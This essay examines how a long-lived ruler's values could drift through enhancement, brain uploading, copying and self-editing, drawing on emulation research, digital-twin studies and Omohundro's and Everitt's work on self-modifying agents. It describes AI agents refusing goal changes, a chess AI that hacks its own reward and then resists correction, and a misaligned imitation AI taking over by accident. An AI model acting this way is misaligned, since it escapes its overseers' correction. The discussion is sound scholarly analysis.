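In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people should avoid *radical enhancement*, which means raising their abilities far beyond the human norm. He argues that people value many activities because they understand what it is like to do them. Spectators care about a great marathon partly because they know what it is like to run, and they would be less interested in a being who could cover the distance in a few minutes. Someone who went far beyond human limits would lose this connection with the achievements and relationships that used to give their life meaning.

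Agar does not think a person's contentment after radical enhancement would prove that the change was good. He compares such enhancement to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, whose victims are happy with what they have become, though viewers don't take this as a reason to join them.

Thinking faster could be enough to estrange a ruler from other people. If Agnes thought a thousand times faster than her daughter, a sentence that took her daughter five seconds to say would seem to Agnes to last about 83 minutes. She might remember that she loved her daughter but find every conversation with her unbearable.

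But a gap in ability does not always destroy affection. Parents understand far more than their two-year-olds and still enjoy playing with them. This is only partly reassuring, because parents were once two themselves and expect the gap to close. If the gap between Agnes and her subjects kept growing, her affection for them might fade toward what people feel for fish in a pond.

A more hopeful reply is that greater intelligence could help people see what they had cared about all along. Confusion, prejudice and bad habits keep people from acting on their values, and a clearer mind might remove these obstacles. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) argues that stimulation can work this way in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, by suppressing unwanted thoughts and so leaving them freer to behave as they really want to.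 The patients Merner and colleagues describe who showed more of a characteristic they had feared losing could be another example.

These patients regained abilities that healthy people already have, and they and their families could judge the result. That makes the hopeful reply fairly convincing for modest enhancement. Agnes would have seen the point if a slightly cleverer version of herself had explained why her prisons were wrong. But the Agnes of year 1 could not understand any explanation of the mathematical structures she cares about in year 210. She would have to take her later self's word that she had wanted them all along, and a self whose values had drifted might sincerely tell her the same.

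### Why reflection could end in several places

It is tempting to think that Agnes's true values are whatever she would care about after learning everything and thinking for long enough. But the answer might depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. Take two that she is likely to meet:

- *Debunking*: ignore any moral feeling that evolution can explain.
- *Trust in feeling*: strong moral feelings are the best evidence anyone has about what matters, so reject any theory that conflicts with them.

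If Agnes first accepts the debunking argument, her strong feelings no longer count as evidence when she hears the case for trusting them, so she rejects it. If she first accepts the case for trusting her feelings, her love for her children gives her a reason to think the debunking argument must be wrong. Either way, she ends up knowing both arguments and sees no reason to change her mind. The two versions of Agnes are equally intelligent and well informed, but one still lives for her children and the other regards her love for them as a leftover from evolution.

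Carlsmith suspects that real minds are like this. Human motives are tangled, and the result of sorting them out may depend on the details of how a person does it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that false beliefs lead to wrong predictions and so get corrected, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of ultimate goals. Yudkowsky is explaining why AI systems might end up with bad goals, and Carlsmith asks which part of the explanation does not apply to people. Most humans might reach similar values if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Moral philosophers have read many of the same arguments and still disagree about the main questions in ethics, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis, though each has had only one lifetime to think about them.

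If the order in which Agnes hears arguments affects what she concludes, drift is harder to tell apart from endorsed change, because there may be several fully informed versions of her who disagree. Her final self's approval cannot settle the matter, because almost any process, including brainwashing, can produce someone who approves of it. In year 1, Agnes could say which ways of changing her mind she trusts, such as reading and debate but not drugs, and that would rule out some changes. But she might be undecided, or she might trust only her bishop to change her mind.

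The different endpoints might still have much in common. If Agnes would condemn torture after almost any course of honest reflection, her subjects could be fairly confident on that point even though nobody could predict her views on copied minds.

### What moral realism would change

*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, moral mistakes may be like mistakes in arithmetic, and a more intelligent ruler might make fewer of them. People who started with different values could then reach the same conclusions, and a large change in a ruler's values might be an improvement.

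Greater intelligence could correct a ruler's values only if it helped the ruler discover moral facts. Street's version of the debunking argument gives a reason to doubt that it would. If moral facts are independent of human attitudes, and natural selection did not favour true beliefs about them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's moral starting points were anywhere near the truth. A cleverer ruler who reasoned from the same starting points might only become more consistently wrong. As Dale and Saad explain, Street concludes that moral facts depend on people's own attitudes and on a procedure for working out what follows from them. On that view, creatures with a different evolutionary history could have different moral facts, and there would be no independent truth against which a ruler could correct their values.

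Learning the moral facts would change what a ruler wants only if she also cared about them. Many swindlers know that fraud is wrong. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some reluctance to do it, but a slight reluctance might not stop a ruler who wanted something else much more.

Even if greater intelligence led a ruler to the moral truth and made her care about it, her values might fall outside the human range. No living person values the structures that Agnes cares about in year 210, but a moral realist can't rule out that those structures matter most. If they do, her values would have improved, but her subjects would still lose their farmland.

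## Uploading and copying a ruler's mind

Agnes Holm uploads in year 130, before she becomes many times more intelligent. Uploading could change her values in two ways. The copying could go wrong, so that the upload never quite shares her values. Or the copying could succeed and the upload's values could change afterwards, because software can do things a body can't, such as run a thousand times faster or work in a thousand offices at once.

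### How each stage of copying could alter values

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Agnes needs an emulation if her values are to hold in situations nobody has tested.

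Making one would take four stages, and her values could change at any of them:

1. Researchers *scan* the brain. They record its activity while its owner is alive, preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Electron microscopes show which cells connect but very little of their chemistry. If the scan missed how strongly Agnes's brain responds to dopamine, the copy might have all her memories and a gambler's cravings.
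2. They *interpret* the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers must then work out how strongly each connection acts, mostly from its appearance. If they filled the gaps with figures typical of other people, the copy might come out a little more ordinary than Agnes.
3. They *simulate* the brain, and must decide what to leave out. Without plasticity, the brain's ability to rewire its own connections, the copy could form no lasting memories. It would keep Agnes's values because it could not learn anything that might change them.
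4. They *connect* the model to a real or virtual body. Somebody has to decide what tiredness, hunger or a hand on the shoulder does to the model. An Agnes who felt nothing when her daughter hugged her might slowly stop wanting to see her.

Nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Candidates include hormones, individual proteins and brain cells other than neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an empirical question, and they deliberately don't address whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

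### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google and the Janelia Research Campus spent a decade mapping the fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many. The zebrafish larva is next in line. Janelia has a draft map of one with about 140,000 neurons, and correcting the draft will take human checkers about 35 working years.

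The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Mapping costs are falling fast, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. No laboratory could afford that, but someone who ruled the world and expected to die without it might be able and willing to pay.

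The most detailed large brain simulation so far is of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. UEC, a Tokyo university, built it with the Allen Institute. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections in 86 regions (UEC, 2025). It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, according to GeekWire. The model had no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave) and only crude senses. Anton Arkhipov, who helped lead the project, said that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

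Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in a worm with about 300. Most recordings last minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits. Anyone who wanted to upload a person would therefore have to infer how the neurons behave from a map of the dead brain, which researchers can't yet do reliably. They hope to learn how from small animals, and Januszewski and Jain report a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva.

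The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and it could shorten that wait.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating. But according to the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team had joined an existing model of a fly's brain to an existing virtual body and chosen by hand how a few brain signals would steer it. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model showed the patterns of activity that real flies use to remember which way they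 are facing.

Two weeks later a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton made the same point with a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* explains that the team trained a network based on a worm's wiring to control a fly's body. If a worm's wiring can control a fly's body, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model contains the right brain.

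### Why a flawed copy could pass a test

The same problem would arise with a ruler. Agnes's ministers might talk to the copy for an hour and hear her jokes, her grudges and her opinion of the finance minister. Even a poor copy would probably get these right, because she had repeated them thousands of times. It might be more likely to get a rare decision wrong, such as whether to fire on a crowd, which she may have faced only twice in her life.

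If the copy and the original would decide differently in one case out of 10,000, a test of 500 decisions would have a 95% chance of finding no difference. A ruler who makes 20 decisions a day makes 730,000 in a century, so the copy would decide differently from the original about 73 times.

Those 73 departures would probably involve serious decisions, because a model is most likely to go wrong in situations unlike the ones its makers used to build and check it. Such situations could include a famine, a nuclear alert or a rebellion led by her own son, which are also when a ruler's values matter most.

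Testers could put the copy through a thousand simulated nuclear alerts, which they could never do with a living ruler. They would learn how the copy responds, but not whether Agnes would have responded the same way, because she never faced most of those alerts and the scan would have destroyed her brain.

### An AI trained to imitate the ruler

A ruler who couldn't wait for brain emulation might settle for an AI that had learned to behave like them. In MacAskill's example, Stalin could either upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. The forum essay *3. Uploading* suggests training a model on people in general and then adjusting it to fit one person.

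Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, and many different minds could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

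Researchers have begun to test imitations of real people, which they call digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises two of the best-known attempts, both of which used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots:

- Park and colleagues (2024) built imitations of just over 1,000 Americans from interviews and surveys. On survey questions the imitations had not seen, they matched people's answers 86% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, for example, their twin would get about 69% right.
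- Twin-2K-500 collected more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. Its basic twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, which was about 88% of what the people themselves managed on a second try. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers checked.

These scores look high partly because many answers are easy to guess. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on 164 outcomes and found an average accuracy of .748, compared with .629 for random guessing. Twins built from a person's detailed answers showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex. The detailed twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher or lower than other people, but the correlation was still modest.

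*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites even weaker results from a set of tests called Psych-201, on which telling an ordinary chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of that person's behaviour. The same research found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant made it behave less like people in general.

An imitation of a dictator might predictably be more ordinary than the original. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* varied less than the people they imitated, so twins of unusual people probably lost some of what made those people unusual. An imitation of someone as unusual as Stalin might be less suspicious than he was, and might have some manners that a company trained into the underlying model. His subjects might welcome these changes, but they would mean that his values had not been preserved.

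A ruler would leave far more material than a survey volunteer, including decades of speeches, orders and private recordings, and newer models may make better use of it. Brain scans could add more. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. But those scans can't pick out single neurons, and records, however extensive, can't show how someone would have acted in a crisis they never faced.

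An imitation of a ruler with the wrong values would be a misaligned AI. A ruler who handed power to it would cause an AI takeover by mistake, and the new government might look and sound exactly like the old one.

### How speed multiplies experience

Suppose the copying works, and the new Agnes starts with exactly the old one's values. At 1,000 times human speed, she would live through 83 years in a month.

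The rates of change that psychologists have measured in ordinary adults give a rough idea of how much Agnes's values would change. With a yearly correlation of .98 and no permanent differences between people, her values after one month would correlate at about .19 with her starting values, and by the end of the year the correlation would be practically zero. If 83% of the differences between people never change, the correlation would still be about .86 after a month and would not fall below .83.

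Those rates may not apply to Agnes, because many of the events that change people, such as children growing up, friends dying and wars breaking out, would still happen at the world's normal pace. She would experience a thousand years between harvests. Most of her life would consist of her own thoughts and the company of anyone else who ran as fast as she did. That might change her less than ordinary life does, or in ways that no study of ordinary life would predict. Long solitary confinement harms many prisoners, so her isolation might harm her too.

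Speed would also make drift easier to notice, because a fast upload could seem like a different person every month. But officials would still need the power to respond, and Agnes's guards might be machines that obey only her.

The hardware for this is a long way off. The human cortex has about 2,100 times as many neurons as the simulated mouse cortex, which ran 32 times slower than real time. Running a human cortex in the same detail at 1,000 times human speed would take about 67 million times Fugaku's computing power, assuming the computation scales with the number of neurons. Simpler models would need far less. In a shorter web version of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10 billion billion operations per second. Running it 1,000 times faster would take about 23,000 Fugakus. An uploaded ruler might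 therefore have to run at about human speed for years before running much faster.

### Why copies would come to disagree

A ruler who copies her mind could personally run the treasury, the army and the courts at the same time, which no earlier ruler could do. Agnes's copies would start with the same values, but by evening one would have spent the day with bankers and another with generals, and their values could begin to diverge.

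The formula for change in one person, with a stable share *s* and a yearly rate *a*, extends to two copies. If nothing that changes one copy also changes the other, the correlation between them *t* years after the copying is

s + (1 − s)a^(2t)

The exponent doubles because both copies are moving. The table uses a yearly rate of .98.

| Years since copying | With the original, no stable share | Between two copies, no stable share | With the original, stable share of 83% | Between two copies, stable share of 83% |
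|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .82 | .67 | .97 | .94 |
| 50 | .36 | .13 | .89 | .85 |
| 100 | .13 | .02 | .85 | .83 |

A correlation near zero would mean that two copies of Agnes were no more alike than two strangers. Real copies would probably stay more alike than the second column implies, because they would read the same news and talk to each other. But the last column may be too high, because copies in different jobs would lose whatever stability came from a person's surroundings rather than the brain.

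Copies with identical values could still be enemies. If Agnes wants her church to flourish, her copies can work together towards that goal, but if she wants people to admire her, each copy will want the admiration for herself. Selfish copies would avoid this conflict only as long as each counted the others as herself. *3. Uploading* argues that uploads would be no more aligned with each other than people are, and that whoever upgraded fastest would rule the rest.

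Some people might care about their copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Believing that the person survives doesn't necessarily mean caring about a copy who is alive at the same time and wants your office. But Shulman adds that even a selfish person has a reason to make copies who care about each other. Someone who makes two copies and cares equally about both will not want them to fight.

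### How selection could change a population of copies

The government's overall values could also shift without any copy's values changing. Suppose 1% of Agnes's copies care a little less than the others about visiting her children, so they work on Sundays and get 10% more done. If each week the government makes new copies in proportion to the work that each kind does, the copies that work on Sundays will make up half of the total after about 48 weeks and 99% after about 96. The government as a whole would then hardly visit the children.

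Shulman expects fierce competition of this sort if anyone can copy emulated workers freely. Owners would keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware, at which point a modest advantage would let one kind of worker price out the rest. Owners would also have a strong reason to try risky changes to the software, because those who refused a change that made workers more productive but sometimes altered their values might go out of business. Shulman warns that this could produce a population that earlier humans would consider worthless. Selection among ordinary copies of Agnes would probably keep the government's values within the human range, but selection among altered copies might push them outside it.

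A ruler who personally decided which copies to multiply could prevent this kind of competition, but her choices would also select for certain traits. If Agnes made more of the copies that seemed most loyal, she would favour both loyal copies and copies that were good at seeming loyal.

### Shulman and Hanson on loyal copies

Shulman thinks competition would favour what he calls *superorganisms*, groups of related copies who are willing to die for the group's aims. One reason is economic. An employer could save a worker's mind when it was rested and undistracted, then run a new copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply output several times. Unlike workers who feared deletion, members of a superorganism would agree to this. The group could also try a new teaching method on thousands of copies, keep the best pupil and delete the others.

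The same willingness to die would make copies politically reliable. Their owner could test a saved mind in staged situations until its loyalties were clear, then run as many copies as the state needed and delete each one before its values had time to drift. There could be enough copies to watch every resident individually. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution as easily as enforce a permanent tyranny. He adds that mixed teams of copies from rival countries could police a treaty between them.

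His most alarming example is a war in which the side that strikes first will win but lose 90% of its population. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of dying, whereas a superorganism would see a loss it could recover from by building new computers.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that animals and human organisations share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the people in a firm more closely than those in a nation. Shulman seems to picture values as a small file that every part of a large system can easily hold, but in a real mind they may be tangled up with everything else. As parts of a system adapt to different jobs, their values may shift too, and finding and correcting every shift could take a lot of resources.

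Hanson thinks that deleting copies before they can drift would also destroy what they had learned. A copy of Agnes who spent twenty years on bridges and another who spent them on tax law could not easily merge into one mind that knew both. If she used a single all-round copy for every job, it would be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility. Ordinary contracts could bring most of the benefits anyway, since a mind can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made. He accepts that workers copied from the same trained mind would cooperate more easily, but sees no reason why this should extend to a whole civilisation.

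Much of Hanson's reply concerns whether superorganisms would win in open competition. A dictator who has already won does not need the most efficient civil service. Agnes could accept mediocre bridges in exchange for a police force that stayed loyal, as real dictators have often preferred loyal generals to good ones. Hanson's objection would matter more if she had foreign rivals with more efficient governments. His point about the effort needed to find small shifts in values applies to her either way.

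In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson adds a reason to doubt that one emulated mind could rule well for very long. He expects such minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, much as old software becomes harder to adapt, so employers would eventually retire them and train younger copies. Stopping the body from ageing would not prevent this, because the cause is experience itself. If he is right, an old upload's values might drift more slowly, but it would also be less able to cope with a changed world. A fast upload would reach that condition sooner, since at 1,000 times human speed it would gain 300 years of experience in less than four months.

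### Which of Stalin's copies would still agree

A government staffed by copies of Stalin could last indefinitely, MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought, if outsiders left it alone.

If copies of Stalin's mind ran the Soviet government, they would at first agree about collective farms and the Americans. They would also agree that Stalin should rule, but each would remember being Stalin and could claim the position for himself. Stalin had two former heads of his secret police shot. The copy now running the secret police would remember giving those orders and know that the copy in the Kremlin remembered it too, so he would have reason to fear the same fate.

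The copies might still cooperate. Before the copying, Stalin could not know which post he would wake up in, so he would have some reason to set rules that protected every copy. The copies would also understand one another better than the members of any past government did. But the rules would work only if the copies followed them, and Stalin had broken promises to colleagues before.

The table shows what five of the copies might be like a hundred years later. It is guesswork, based on the idea that people adapt to what they do all day.

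| Copy | A century of experience | Likely quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Party leader | Obedience and praise | Resents any limit on his power |
| Head of the secret police | Reports of plots, some of them real | Suspects the party leader |
| General on the border | Exercises, shortages, a few small wars | Wants more money and his own command |
| Director of a tractor factory | Impossible targets and missing parts | Lies to the planners, who are also Stalin |
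| Copy in storage, never run | None | Would find all the others disloyal |

Copies in similar jobs, such as two police chiefs in neighbouring provinces, would probably agree with each other most. The stored copy would agree perfectly with the Stalin of the 1950s, and possibly with nobody else. If the regime regularly replaced its officials with fresh copies from storage, as Shulman suggests, many more of them would think like the Stalin of the 1950s, but the government could hardly learn.

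Some beliefs might survive in all five copies of Stalin because the copies were rewarded for them in every post. Each copy has something to lose if an ordinary Russian takes office, so they could quarrel for a century and still agree that only a Stalin may govern. Rule by Stalins could therefore outlast Stalin's own values. Communism might become a formality for most of the copies, and a coup by the one serving as general would bring in a ruler with different aims, much as a change of ruler does now.

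Having many copies would also make a rebellion more likely. If 100,000 copies held office and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning against the leader in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one rebel each year. A lone rebel running a tractor factory could do little harm, but several copies might rebel together, because an argument or a bribe that won over one would have a good chance of working on the rest. If Stalin had trained an imitation of himself instead of uploading, every copy would also share any mistake in the imitation from the start.

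## Rulers who edit their own motives

An uploaded ruler who feared that her copies would turn on her could edit them to be loyal, and she could use the same tools on herself. Experience and copying errors change people's values whether or not they agree to it, but a ruler can review a proposed edit and reject it. That is some reason for hope, because a ruler who cares about something has a motive to reject any edit that would stop her caring about it.

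### Why an agent would refuse to change its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI would protect its goals from change. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a machine that loves books. An arsonist suggests an edit that would make it want to burn them. The machine predicts that it would burn books after the edit, which is terrible by its current goals, so it refuses, even though it would be happy with the new goal once it had been edited.

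The argument also applies to humans. If Agnes Holm loves her children, she has a reason to refuse an edit that would make her indifferent to them, because she would then neglect them.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored goals, or an agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence, and it matters most for rulers. Suppose Agnes edits herself so that she will take revenge on any plotter, however much it harms her, and then shows her generals the edit. This gives them a good reason not to plot, so the edit may be sensible by her present goals, but she would remain vengeful long after the last dangerous general had died.

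### The formal version

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent which edits itself only for a definite gain will not change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) extended the result to agents that may also make edits with no apparent gain or loss.

In their model, an agent acts in steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses which version of itself will act next. Its goals are a function *u* that scores each step between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with this one. The agent values an option as the expected total of

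u(this step) + γ × u(next step) + γ² × u(the step after) + …

Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent will make only harmless edits if it uses its present *u* to score every future step and predicts those steps assuming that its edited version will make the choices. They call such an agent *realistic* and compare it with two agents that each fail one of these conditions.

| Agent | Goals it uses to score the future | Whose choices it predicts | Response to a harmful edit |
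|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goals | The edited self's | Refuses |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | The present self's | Doesn't care, so may damage itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | Whatever goals it will have by then | Either | Accepts if the new goals are easier to satisfy |

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a program. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its goals with a function that gives the maximum score whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, and would then only have to stop anyone from changing its goals back. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because it wants to win at chess and would foresee that its edited self would no longer try to win.

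A hedonistic ruler would edit herself to be delighted with the country whatever its condition. An ignorant one might delete her guilt to sleep better, without considering how she would govern afterwards.

### Why people don't meet the conditions

The theorem also makes four assumptions, none of which holds for people. The agent must have one consistent set of goals, always pick the best option and know which of its actions will change it. Finally, the agent's goals must not make editing good or bad in itself.

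Human rulers have conflicting desires. Agnes may want to forgive her rebellious son and also want to see him suffer. Her present goals give her reasons both for and against an edit that would make her more forgiving, so her choice may depend on which feeling is stronger when she decides.

People also don't know all their own desires. Omohundro expects an AI to study itself in detail and make its goals explicit before it edits anything. In year 1, Agnes could not have said which of her three reasons for giving to the orphanage mattered most.

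Many people also have desires about their desires. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI on LessWrong, points out that people already pay to change what they want. Users of the drug Ozempic may spend hundreds of dollars a month to feel less hungry. Most Christians want to become better Christians, which partly means wanting different things.

A commenter replied that someone who gives up some appetite for a longer life is sacrificing a lesser goal to a greater one, as a rational agent should. The commenter suggested that you can find out what you really care about by asking why you want a thing until the answer is that you just want it. That is a fair reply about Ozempic, but Dearnaley doubts that most people have sorted their wants this way, partly because evolution made people treat things like food and water as ends in themselves. A ruler who mistook an end for a means could delete something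 she cared about, believing it was only an obstacle.

Finally, people make bad choices even when they know what they want. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how the theorem changes when agents are imperfect. An agent that always chooses perfectly by slightly wrong goals or beliefs loses some value, but the loss does not grow over time, because the agent keeps refusing edits that look bad by its nearly correct goals.

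An agent that chooses imperfectly can get steadily worse. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, the worst-case loss after *t* steps is

ε / γ^(t − 1)

until the agent has nothing left to lose. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, damage ten steps away counts for only about a third as much as damage now, so a small mistake today can let through an edit that does great harm later. The most such an agent could ever hope to gain is 10. If ε is 0.01, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01 and passes 10 at step 67. For an agent that chooses perfectly but has goals that are wrong by the same 0.01, the loss is about 0.2 however long it runs.

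These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody else can correct it. The second assumption is unusual for software but describes an all-powerful ruler quite well.

### Side effects, moods and deleted empathy

An edit can do more than the ruler intended, as existing drugs and implants sometimes do. Even an edit that changes exactly one desire carries this risk, because the ruler may not know what that desire was for. Dearnaley would refuse a pill that abolished thirst because thirst, though unpleasant, keeps people alive.

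Other feelings have less obvious uses. Suppose Agnes deletes the anxiety she feels before public appearances. That anxiety also made her ask what her subjects were complaining about. A year later she has stopped asking, and after ten years she no longer cares what they think. She never chose to stop caring, but she had cared mostly because she was anxious.

An edit can also outlast the mood that prompted it. On the night after a bomb kills her driver, Agnes is furious with the province the bombers came from, and she makes her hatred of it permanent. Without the edit, she would probably have calmed down by spring, but now she can't. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because her goals that night did favour the edit.

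The blogger Scott Alexander gives a milder example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. He starts a computer game in the evening, meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth a little lost sleep. At ten past, another ten minutes seem worth it too, and he is still playing at sunrise. His case is milder because he can go to bed early the following night, while Agnes would wake up every morning with the same hatred.

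Some edits to a ruler's motives also remove his wish to undo them. Imagine a ruler who decides that his empathy is a weakness, because it keeps him awake after he signs death warrants and his rivals have learned to send their children to plead for them. He switches it off for a month, planning to restore it if he doesn't like the result.

A ruler who removes his empathy for a month as an experiment will have no empathy when he reviews the results. He has slept well and worked quickly, and pleading children no longer bother him. He remembers feeling sorry for people, much as an adult remembers being afraid of the dark. He sees no reason to bring the feeling back, so he makes the change permanent. A side effect such as constant headaches would have made him end the experiment early, but this edit removed the feelings that would have made him object to it.

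If the ruler had valued other people's feelings for their own sake, he would have foreseen that his edited self would ignore them and refused the edit, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But he thought of empathy as a defect in his faculties, like poor eyesight.

Whether this counts as value drift depends on whether the earlier ruler would have approved had he known everything. He might have accepted the better sleep but been horrified to learn that ten years later he would starve a province to save on transport. His subjects might still be spared the worst harm if he had other reasons for decency, such as a religious duty to feed the poor. His lack of empathy would still be within the human range, since some people already feel very little. Dearnaley puts the share of sociopaths at 2% to 4%, and expects most people to want to edit sociopathy out of humanity once they can. A ruler who began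 with little empathy could use the same tool to give himself more, but only if he already wanted to.

### Gandhi's pills

A ruler who carefully checked every edit could still end up with very different values, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains this with an imaginary Gandhi. Somebody offers him $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, as Omohundro would predict, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it.

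The next pill in the thought experiment would make Gandhi only 1% less reluctant to kill, and he would receive a million dollars for taking it. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. He accepts, and is then offered the same deal again.

Suppose Gandhi decides he can trust himself down to 95% of his original pacifism, so he plans to take five pills and stop. When he then has to decide about the sixth, he cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people.

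Alexander thinks it would be odd to refuse even the first pill, since it is almost free money. He suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance, which he calls a *Schelling fence*. The name comes from *Schelling point*, used here for an arbitrary point that becomes special because people treat it as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his own oath, he could give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he took a sixth. The Gandhi at 95% would be eager to make the same arrangement at 90%, but the original Gandhi's promise would already bind him.

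The exact number matters less than who chooses it, because only the original Gandhi still has all of his values. A ruler would have more trouble finding an enforcer like Gandhi's friend. The friend can destroy the possessions even if Gandhi begs him not to, but nobody in Agnes's empire can do anything she forbids.

Gandhi knows that each pill makes him worse, but a ruler might make a series of edits that each look like moral progress. LessWrong users have argued about an imaginary man who keeps changing himself to become more altruistic. He extends his concern to all creatures that can feel, then to everything alive, and finally to objects, until he can't bear to see a rock destroyed. The commenters disagreed about where he went wrong. One blamed the first step, while another thought every step except the last had a reason behind it.

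### How far 500 edits could go

If each edit keeps 99% of the ruler's remaining original values, the share left after *n* edits is 0.99 to the power *n*. That share is 95% after five edits, where Gandhi planned to stop. It falls to half after 69 edits and to 0.7% after 500. A ruler who made one edit a month would reach 500 edits in about 42 years.

That calculation assumes that every edit pushes the same way. If each edit went in a random direction, some would partly cancel others. The average squared distance from the starting point grows by one with every edit, so after *n* edits the typical distance is the square root of *n*. After 500 edits, the ruler would typically have moved about as far as 22 edits in one direction would take her.

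The table compares the two cases. For random edits, it uses the typical distance instead of the number of edits. The last row represents one edit a month for 300 years.

| Edits | Original values left if all push one way | Typical distance if random | Original values left if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 2 steps | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 8 steps | 92% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 22 steps | 80% |
| 3,600 | Practically none | 60 steps | 55% |

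A ruler's edits would probably fall somewhere in between, and even a slight bias in one direction makes a large difference. If 55% of the edits pushed one way and 45% pushed the other, 3,600 edits would move her an average of 360 steps in the favoured direction and leave less than 3% of her original values. Such a bias might arise if she edits herself to make her work more comfortable, because she will then remove guilt and doubt more often than she adds them.

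The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure 1% of a person's values. The changes also need not compound forever. If Agnes loved her children so much that she rejected every edit that affected that love, the love could survive any number of changes to her taste in music.

### Choosing unshakeable certainty

The same tools can stop values from changing. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, a zealot uses them to choose unshakeable certainty. MacAskill uses the term *strong self-modification* for the power to choose one's beliefs and desires this precisely.

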